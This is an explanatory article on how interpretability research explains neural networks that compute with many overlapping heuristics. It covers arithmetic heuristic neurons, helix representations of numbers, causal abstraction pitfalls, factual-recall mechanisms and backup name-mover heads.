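# How to explain neural networks that compute with many overlapping heuristics

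## What a network of overlapping heuristics is, and what an explanation of it is for

Some neural networks compute an answer by adding up the effects of many heuristics. A heuristic here is a simple function inside the network that responds to one pattern in the input and favours some outputs. No heuristic is sufficient for the answer on its own, and few are necessary, because others favour the same outputs. This is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, because researchers may find no single algorithm to describe.

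Whether that matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. The paper's goals include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing its internals, and predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tried. This definition doesn't require the explanation to be an algorithm. A list of rule types, a graph, a statistical summary or a proof might also meet it. Each of these is an explanatory form, meaning the kind of thing a researcher offers as the explanation.

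### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies the sum by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

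Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Let x be the starting vector at the last position, v₁ to vₙ the vectors that the attention and MLP parts add there, and u the column of the unembedding that belongs to "basketball". Then

logit("basketball") = u·x + u·v₁ + u·v₂ + … + u·vₙ.

(Most models rescale the sum just before the unembedding, so the split is exact only for a given scale.) Each part directly raises or lowers every logit. Ten parts could each add 0.5 to "basketball" and together make it the model's answer, though no one part would have been enough. Parts also act indirectly, because what an early layer adds changes the input to later layers, and these indirect effects cause most of the difficulty.

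### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that represents something identifiable in the input or output, such as "this text is in French". A heuristic can work on features. In an example from *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, a certain MLP layer processes "Michael Jordan" and adds "professional basketball player" to the part of the residual stream that holds occupations.

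A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may need to represent many more features than that. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that partly overlap. This overlap causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up some of its neighbours. In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, can represent both if each is zero or positive and they are seldom active together. The positive part of h equals f₁ whenever f₂ is off, and the size of the negative part equals f₂ whenever f₁ is off. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that, as the features become rarer, a decoder of this kind recovers both almost perfectly, whereas the best linear decoder captures only half the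 variance of each.

The idea behind *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), is that potential concepts vastly outnumber neurons, so a network can benefit from compressing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that do this, but called it "very unclear" what would generalise to real ones. This compression, called superposition, would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues note another possible explanation, which is that perfectly perpendicular features also produce such neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons. Under either explanation, listing a network's neurons does not identify its heuristics.

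A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that a researcher claims carries out a given task. For the prompt above, it might consist of two attention heads (the separate units of an attention part) that move the name to the last position and one MLP that supplies the sport. Because single neurons are hard to read, researchers often look for circuits in a transcoder instead, which is a trained substitute for a network layer that computes nearly the same output through sparse, more readable features. A transcoder might have one unit for Michael Jordan, whom the original MLP represents across hundreds of neurons. Readable labels still call for some suspicion. Sparse autoencoders are a related tool that reconstructs a layer's activity rather than its computation. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close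 to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means removing it or replacing its activity with an average, and seeing what changes. If ablating the MLP in the example lowers the logit for "basketball" by 2, the MLP contributed to that answer. A drop of 0.1 is harder to interpret. The remaining parts may have made up for some of the loss, which is known as self-repair, or the MLP may belong to a long tail of parts whose small effects add up to a substantial one.

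Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces the network's behavior when run in its place. For example, suppose we ablate everything except a circuit of twenty parts, and the circuit's top choice matches the full network's on 90 out of 100 prompts. The circuit is 90% faithful by that measure on those prompts, but another measure or set of prompts could give a different number.

### One compact procedure or many partial rules

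In one psychological test, a child sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different objects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a three-step procedure for this test. It compares the objects in the first pair and stores the result in B₁, does the same for the second pair and stores the result in B₂, then compares B₁ with B₂ to get the answer. This kind of explanation is short, covers every input, and has no unnecessary parts. For example, forcing B₂ to its opposite value always flips the answer. The explanation also extends to pairs that nobody has tested, such as pairs of arrows when only faces have been used.

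Neural networks sometimes learn compact procedures, though not always the ones a person would choose. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It solved the task with a Fourier transform, a method that researchers recognised only afterwards. By contrast, the same review describes image models that rely on texture and recognise elephants by their hide, and some that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

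Suppose a classifier adds 2 points for wrinkled grey hide, 2 for the outline of a trunk, 1 for tusks and 1 for dry grass, and answers "elephant" at 3 points or more. An ordinary photograph of an elephant scores 6. Ablating any single rule leaves a score of at least 4, so a researcher who removes the rules one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. No rule reaches 3 on its own. "It recognises elephants" is a good summary for ordinary photographs, but it fails for a wrinkled grey sofa on dry grass, which scores exactly 3. Predicting that mistake requires knowing the rules and their weights, which is easy with four rules. A language model may have many thousands, and when it does arithmetic it seems to resemble the elephant classifier more than the clock.

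### The heuristics hypothesis and the logic gates

*The Heuristics Hypothesis* extends this picture to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function learned from the training data, such as a Boolean operation or a lookup. It claims that a bag of heuristics is "all there is", meaning that it is a useful model of what networks compute, including any search or planning they do. It also claims, less confidently, that a bag of heuristics is "all you need", meaning that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them would be enough for artificial general intelligence.

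According to the post, an explanation should be faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible. Several different explanations of the same computation may meet these criteria. The author defines three grades of success. In a weak victory, researchers can break any single run of the network into heuristics, perhaps a thousand to a million of them, and rebuild the output from those alone. A medium victory covers all the heuristics for a class of inputs that people would call a task, and a strong victory covers the whole model. The author acknowledges that listing the heuristics behind one answer, as in a weak victory, may not show what the network would do on a different input.

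The hypothesis's main weakness, according to the author, is that some versions of it are unfalsifiable, because almost anything can be decomposed into heuristics if the bag is large enough. In the author's view, the testable claim that remains is that people will be able to understand the decomposition. A reader of the post objected that this does not follow, because a computer made of millions of logic gates is almost impossible to understand even though each gate is as easy to understand as a part can be. The author replied that automated tools could do much of the interpretation, that people would seldom need to understand so many heuristics at once, and that the bag would still be easier to understand than the raw model.

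That last point is plausible, but the objection stands, because evidence that the parts are readable is not evidence that the whole is. The same critic suggested turning the idea into a real hypothesis by specifying limits on how the parts connect, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five below it and influences fewer than five above. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before committing to any such limit. The post also acknowledges a problem with the evidence. Simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures, so researchers would report many of them even if networks mostly worked some other way.

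### When no short algorithm exists

"There is no single algorithm" cannot be literally true of a network, since its matrices, together with the non-linear functions applied between them, specify exactly what to compute. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, considers this case and argues that such a description, though formally an algorithm, is not informative, because an algorithm should also be something that people can grasp and pass on. He proposes a condition on length. Fix a function f that grows more slowly than its argument, so that f(n)/n tends to zero. A program P has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

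size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

With f(n) = √n, a program of size one billion would need an algorithm of size about 32,000. Seiller leaves the choice of f open, and the verdict for any one network depends entirely on that choice.

He then states that the share of programs of size n with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows. There are about 2ⁿ programs of n bits but only about 2^f(n) descriptions of f(n) bits, so nearly all programs lack a succinct algorithm. This argument only works with a fixed procedure for turning each algorithm back into a program. Without one, a single step labelled "run this network" would count as a very short algorithm.

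The proposition concerns programs in general, and training does not pick parameters at random, so it is uncertain how much the proposition applies to trained networks. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks have a recoverable short structure. Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that they sometimes do, including networks in which a general method replaced memorised answers during training. A failed search for a short description does not show that none exists, because no general procedure finds the shortest description of a program. In practice, "no single algorithm" means that nobody has found a description much shorter than the network that still accounts for what it does.

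A network with many heuristics can still have a short description. If ten thousand rules all follow one template, describing them takes little more space than the template and a list of its settings, whereas unrelated rules have to be written out one by one.

### Why a matching algorithm explains little

A researcher might guess an algorithm and check whether the network matches it, without analyzing the network's parts. Causal abstraction is the formal version of this check. If the guess is the three-step procedure for pairs, the researcher picks a component of the network's activity to represent B₂, runs the network on one input, and replaces that component's value with its value from another input. The procedure is an abstraction of the network if, for all pairs of inputs, the output changes as it would if B₂ were swapped in the procedure. A single neuron rarely encodes the variable, so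 the researcher first applies a mapping that re-expresses the network's activity in other coordinates, and usually trains that mapping to make the match as good as possible.

Whether an algorithm matches a network depends on how flexible the mapping between them can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with unrestricted mappings, any algorithm can be matched to any network under five assumptions they consider reasonable. The assumptions are that inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still lead to every output, the algorithm fits into the network's order of computation, and the network solves the task. In their experiments, language models had to complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned, and the candidate algorithm tracked the order of the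 names. Flexible mappings matched this algorithm perfectly even to models with random weights, which cannot do the task and so violate the last assumption. The theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that it can be learned or that it works on new inputs. On a different task, the match for one candidate algorithm stayed near 50% with every mapping the team tried.

False matches also occur with linear mappings, which most researchers use and which had seemed safe, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features*. They looked for a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, while it added two-digit numbers. The sum of 27 and 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should turn 91 into 81. Pure rotations of the activity yielded no such variable. A slightly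 freer linear mapping did, but it had combined two directions that are unrelated when the model runs normally. One separates sums with a carry from sums without, and the other happens to move the answer by ten. When the team deleted the two-dimensional space found by the mapping, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random spaces of the same size. They concede that self-repair could hide some of the damage. Still, the model hardly seems to need this variable, even though intervening on it controls the answer so well. They conclude that a match is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to reflect the model's actual reasoning.

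### Four tests for an explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm it matches, however contrived the mapping, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. They think a good explanation describes a system's competence compactly and helps predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Safety work also requires assurances about inputs that an attacker may choose. These requirements give four tests for any form of explanation: compression, recovery, prediction and guarantee.

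Compression measures how much shorter the explanation is than the network, counting everything a user needs to apply the explanation. "The model uses a few kinds of rule" is short, but if predicting an answer requires the full list of rules, that list counts as part of the explanation. Recovery is the share of the network's behaviour that the explanation reproduces, and a recovery figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured and on which inputs. Compression and recovery trade off against each other. A printout of all the weights reproduces all the behaviour with no compression, while the sentence "it recognises elephants" is very short but reproduces almost none of it.

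Prediction is about inputs that weren't used to build the explanation, especially unfamiliar ones like the sofa. A mapping trained to produce a match can do well on its training data and still fail on these inputs, and a list of the heuristics behind one answer may not apply to them at all.

A guarantee about a model's behaviour can be average-case or worst-case. An average-case guarantee is about behaviour over a specified distribution of inputs, for example that the model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one in ten thousand conversations of the kind its users have. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a specified set, for example that no prompt under fifty tokens will produce dangerous instructions. An explanation that recovers 99% of behaviour may be enough for an average-case guarantee, if the missing 1% is harmless. It gives no worst-case guarantee, because an attacker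 can search for inputs on which the unexplained remainder determines the answer.

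## Arithmetic in language models: sorting neurons by the kind of rule they apply

One way to explain a network that computes with many heuristics is to sort the heuristics into a few types. Arithmetic suits this approach because every prompt has one right answer, and a rule such as "the result is even" either fits a prompt or doesn't. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that a few thousand neurons in a language model each apply a simple rule, and that the combined effect of these rules on the logits produces the answer. It concludes that the models neither use a general method, such as column addition, nor recall answers from their training data.

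### From a prompt to 3,200 neurons

The team studied Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt has four tokens, as in "226 - 68 =". The numbers run from 0 to 300 and the answer is also a single token, so the model has to produce 158 in one step. To find the circuit, the team used only prompts that the model answers correctly. Llama3-8B gets 97% of the additions right, but GPT-J gets 23%.

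The team used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on "226 - 68 =", replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with its output on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities shifted from 158 towards 38. In Llama3-8B, three attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. A linear classifier can extract the answer accurately only at this position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

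These parts, together with the first MLP and a few heads specific to each operation, form the circuit. The team measured its faithfulness by replacing everything else with its average activity. Let NL be the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so that NL is 1 when the model is right. Then

faithfulness = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(full model) − NL(nothing)),

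where "nothing" means that averages replace every part. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations. This doesn't mean that it gets 96% of the sums right, because a correct answer with 98% of the highest logit still loses.

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, which depends on the prompt. When the team patched neurons one at a time, very few had a large effect. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 over 16 layers. The sets for different operations only partly overlap.

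### Five types of rule

The team plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, and many plots showed recognisable patterns. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. This is a direct heuristic, which responds to both operands together and promotes the matching results. An indirect heuristic responds to a single operand, for instance when the first number is even. It often adds information for later layers to use, without promoting particular answers.

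By looking at the plots, the researchers arrived at five types:

| Type | The neuron is active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | addition, result between 240 and 270 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | subtraction, result divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | an operand or the result has given digits in given places | addition, tens digit of the result is 6 |
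| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | subtraction, favouring "0" |
| Multi-result | a division has one of two to four unrelated results | division, result 4, 5 or 7 |

An automatic procedure then matched neurons to rules. If k prompts fit a rule, such as "the result ends in 8", the procedure lists the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and counts how many fit the rule. For a direct heuristic, it first multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer, so the list contains the prompts on which the neuron contributes most to the correct answer. If at least 60% of the listed prompts fit the rule, the neuron gets that rule as a label. One neuron can have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation got at least one.

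The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. About a tenth of results end in 8, so a neuron unrelated to last digits should match that rule at about 10%. About half of results are even, so an unrelated neuron should match "the result is even" at about 50%, and a modest preference for even results would put it above 60%. Nikankin and colleagues had no true labels to compare with and chose the threshold using hand estimates of false matches.

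### How weak rules single out one number

In this constructed example, three rules apply to "226 - 68 =". The first, "the result is between 150 and 180", is the actual rule of neuron 12439 and leaves 31 candidates. The second, "the result ends in 8", reduces these to 158, 168 and 178. The third, "the result is between 140 and 165", leaves only 158.

The network adds logits, however, and doesn't cross out candidates. Suppose each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number it favours:

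| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 140 to 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 and 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The other 15 numbers from 150 to 165 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All other numbers have 1 or 0, so 158 leads by 1. With addition, though, a rule can partly fail. If the "ends in 8" neuron is only half as active as usual, 158 drops to 2.5, and a stray 0.6 in favour of 157 is enough to produce a wrong answer. A fourth rule, such as one favouring numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, would give 158 some of the elephant classifier's redundancy.

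### Removing rules, wrong answers and training

To test whether the labels predict the model's behaviour, the team ablated all the neurons with one label, such as "the first number is even", and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that don't. On the fitting prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on the others. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons are inactive on prompts that fit their rule, and other rules that favour the right answer also apply to each prompt. Self-repair may also hide part of the damage.

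In a second test, the team worked out which rules apply to each prompt and ablated the neurons that best match those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons whose labels don't apply. The comparison is a little uneven, because the first group contained the best matches and the second was random. Even so, the difference was large and appeared in all four models, so the labels do help identify which neurons matter for which prompt.

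The labels are less useful for predicting mistakes. The team compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, although the team had expected too few rules to apply. But together those neurons added somewhat less to the correct answer's logit, like the half-active neuron in the constructed example. Predicting an error therefore requires knowing how active each neuron is on that particular prompt, which a label doesn't record.

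The team also checked whether the rules had replaced some earlier method during training. They examined public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of neurons took shape gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons from the final set accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average. Ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so they found no sign of a competing method. However, even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right.

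### Numbers on a helix

A rival account describes addition in similar models as a single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers below 100. They propose that a model represents a number a by nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A fixed matrix turns these into a vector in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial that repeats every T numbers. The T = 10 dial shows the last digit, the T = 2 dial shows whether the number is even, and the T = 100 dial shows roughly how large it is. A single dial combined with the steadily growing term a traces a helix, and the researchers also call the four-dial version a helix.

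Adding b then means turning every dial forward by b steps. For 38 + 25, the hand on the ten-step dial moves from 8 to 3, the hand on the two-step dial moves from even to odd, and the hand on the hundred-step dial moves from 38 to 63. A network could compute the new positions with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This is a form of the Clock algorithm, the Fourier method that the small transformer learned for modular addition.

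The evidence comes mostly from GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the model's representation of the first number. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number and inserted the fitted vector for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. At the last position, MLPs 14 to 18 seem to build the helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits for the answer.

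They also went down to single neurons. About 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, are enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the prompts. For each one, they modelled the input to its non-linearity as

N(a, b) = Σ cₜ t + Σ cₜ,ₜ′ cos(2π(t − dₜ,ₜ′)/t′),

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, t′ runs over the four periods, and the c's and d's are fitted numbers. This replaces the 4,096 input weights of each neuron with 27 fitted numbers. The fitted versions gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. That is a stricter test than Nikankin and colleagues set for their labels, which they used to choose neurons to ablate, without running idealised rules in the neurons' place.

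Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the network turns the dials, so it is a guess that the network uses the trigonometric identity. The helix for a + b fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and they think this model probably uses modified algorithms.

GPT-J's mistakes don't show whether it uses heuristics. Over 70% of its wrong numbers are ten too low or ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to the final logits, which rise and fall with a period of ten, so numbers ten away from the answer also get high logits. But a set of heuristics with many last-digit rules and few narrow ranges would produce the same errors.

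### Whether the rules are pieces of the helix

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but the two may partly describe the same neurons. A cosine with period 10 that peaks at 8 is highest for results ending in 8, so a neuron that is active only near the peak would be labeled "ends in 8". The helix would also explain how the network combines the last digits of the two operands, which it must do before a neuron can respond to the last digit of the result, and which the label doesn't explain.

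*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this connection. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model answers such month questions by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the layer's share of the addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

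The group with period 2 has two neurons, one for odd results and one for even results, which look much like modulo heuristics. When the team set both to zero, probability moved to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. Groups with longer periods are harder to describe one neuron at a time. In the period-5 group, each neuron adds an arrow in a plane, with a length that depends on the neuron's activation. The sum of the arrows points to the correct remainder, so a label on one neuron would miss what the group computes.

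On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a signal from one input by a signal from the other, the kind of product the rotation identity needs. On plain sums, all 28 mix both numbers in both factors, so even this study doesn't fully explain how the network turns the dials. It also covers only one layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues labelled neurons in 16. Many of their direct heuristics may belong to the later stage, when the network converts a finished sum into logits.

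Some labels don't fit the helix. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, and the example in the table above responds to multiples of 8. None of these periods is among the helix's four or the six that Feucht and colleagues found. Either the models use something besides those known periods, or some labels only loosely match what the neurons do. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the whole list describes pieces of a common procedure, but a good part of it probably does.

 

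The neurons can also be grouped by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups for units, tens and hundreds. When they ran 347 + 231 = 578 but gave the units neurons their activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the expected answer in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The main tests avoided sums with carries, where the digits depend on one another. Labels by rule, by period and by digit each capture part of the same activity, so the choice depends partly on what a researcher looks for.

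An account of one model also may not hold for another. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that several strategies work when models learn addition from scratch with single-token answers, and that the representation a model learns depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training.

### The same sums in words and code

If the labels describe how a model does arithmetic, they should still apply when the same calculation is written in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this on three Llama-3 models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026). They wrote each calculation in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code, found the most important neurons for each format, and kept those common to all three formats. Llama-3-8B retained nearly all its performance on addition and subtraction when they replaced every late MLP neuron except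 the shared ones with averages. Performance fell quickly when they ablated the shared neurons, but ablating random neurons did little damage.

The team then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits. But these neurons sit at the last position in the late layers, where the network writes its answer, so copying their activations largely copies the answer. The result shows that the same neurons can output the answer in each format, but doesn't explain why their activations were wrong in the failed run.

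The labels transferred between formats less well than the neurons did. A rule family is a rule type together with its target, such as "result range" or "operand modulo". On average across the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had the same set of families in all three formats, though for addition 53.9% did. Partial agreement was higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the sets for any two formats. All of these figures were well above chance, but a neuron's label on symbolic sums often doesn't fully describe what it does in a word problem.

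*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared text and image versions of five tasks, including arithmetic, in three models that accept both. The text and image circuits for the same task shared only 18% of their components on average, but the parts that process the question and produce the answer still worked when the team swapped them between formats. A list of neurons identified with text can therefore fail to apply to images, even where different neurons perform the same function.

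### What the list of types leaves out

People defined the types by looking at plots, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this favours patterns people recognise. The labels also depend on the available settings. The procedure only tries certain intervals, so a neuron that is active for numbers from 105 to 205 is labelled "100 to 200". The 9% of neurons without a label, nearly 300 for each operation, measurably affect the answers, and the researchers say these neurons may follow rules nobody has recognised. Naganna and colleagues found a larger proportion of unlabelled neurons among their shared neurons in Llama-3-8B, where 594 of 784 had a label for addition and 424 of 768 for division.

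The list of five types is short, but predicting an answer from it requires much more information. The modulo type alone has 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, each of which can apply to either operand or to the result. The prediction also requires every neuron's activation on the prompt and its output vector, and using all of this would reproduce most of the original computation. The helix explanation is more compact because one formula covers many neurons, though it has been tested on a narrower set of sums.

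The recovery figure of 0.96 is for the circuit with its real heads and MLPs, and the study didn't measure how well the labels alone would do. The labels support average-case predictions about damage, for example that ablating the neurons for even first numbers will hurt sums with an even first number more than others. They don't identify which sums the intact model will get wrong, so they can't support a guarantee that it will get any particular set of sums right.

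## Factual recall and name prediction: mechanisms that add up and replace one another

A list of rule types doesn't show how the rules combine, so some researchers have tried to explain that directly. They name a few mechanisms, measure which outputs each one makes more likely, and observe how the rest of the network responds when one is missing. They have mostly studied two tasks, recalling a fact and completing a sentence with the right name.

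### Four mechanisms behind one fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, handles prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They compared two sets of possible answers. The first contains facts about the subject, the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". The second contains answers that suit the relation "is in the country of", such as "Italy" and "Spain". The correct answer, "Italy", is in both sets.

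Their main tool is direct logit attribution, which measures how much a part of the model adds directly to the logit of a token such as "Italy". An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads from, so they could split each head's contribution into a share from the subject, "The Colosseum", and a share from the relation, "is in the country of". They call a head a subject head if the subject's share is on average more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise.

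Subject heads promote facts about the subject regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". On the same prompt, relation heads promote many countries, and which ones they favour hardly changes with the subject. Patching the top few relation heads did not lower average performance, which suggests that these heads don't use the subject even indirectly. Mixed heads promote both facts about the subject and answers that fit the relation. The MLPs at the last position promote many countries without favouring the right one.

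With made-up numbers, the four mechanisms might contribute these logits:

| Candidate | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Spain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The subject heads can't separate Italy from Rome, and the relation heads can't separate Italy from Spain, but the sum of their outputs puts Italy 3 logits ahead.

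Chughtai and colleagues call a model's method additive if it meets three conditions. Several parts must each directly raise the correct logit. Their effects on the other answers must differ in kind. And their contributions must reinforce one another on the correct answer, even if some parts alone would have produced a different answer. Their toy example is a test for divisibility by 6, in which one circuit adds 1 for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and the model answers "yes" above 1.5. The number 12 scores 2, while 8 and 9 score 1. The second condition excludes a model that runs the same circuit twice to increase its confidence.

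They suggest two reasons why training might favour this method. Adding up several shallow circuits takes fewer consecutive steps than running one precise circuit. Stray logits for wrong answers also do little harm, because the final conversion to probabilities exaggerates the right answer's lead.

The account fits the model's output, where many wrong facts about the subject and many wrong answers to the question rank high. It also offers a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with "A". The subject heads read A and write B, and training them to do this doesn't help the model recall A from B. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence indirect, and the curse was already known when they proposed the explanation. They also used few prompts, all handwritten, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend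 more on the subject in larger models.

A later layer may also partly cancel a contribution to the sum. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that, in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, much further from 0 than chance would produce in a space of 4,096 dimensions. When the team changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. They think that layers write candidate features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones.

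If a head adds 2 to the logit for "Italy" and the next layer removes 0.5 of that, direct logit attribution still credits the head with 2. The seven families don't include Pythia, and the effect was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it is unclear how much the effect distorts the attribution scores for factual recall.

### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, chooses between two names. For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The team measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

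They found a circuit of 26 heads that resembles a short algorithm. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to reduce how much the last heads attend to "John". These last heads, called name movers (mainly three heads in layers 9 and 10), then copy the remaining name to the output. Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the correct name, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. Chughtai and colleagues object that comparing "Mary" with "John" assumes the answer is a name, so the circuit doesn't explain why the model predicts a name rather than some other word.

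Next, the team ablated all the name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers selected the eight with the most direct influence as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so would favour networks that can work without any one part.

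The 26-head circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. However, faithfulness can't reveal a missing backup. Suppose a model contains two complete circuits, either of which is enough for the answer. Each is perfectly faithful by itself, but describing only one omits half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same damage. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the model and K a set of heads to remove from both, then

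incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

This was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found values up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without backups or negative name movers was less complete but scored better on faithfulness. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit.

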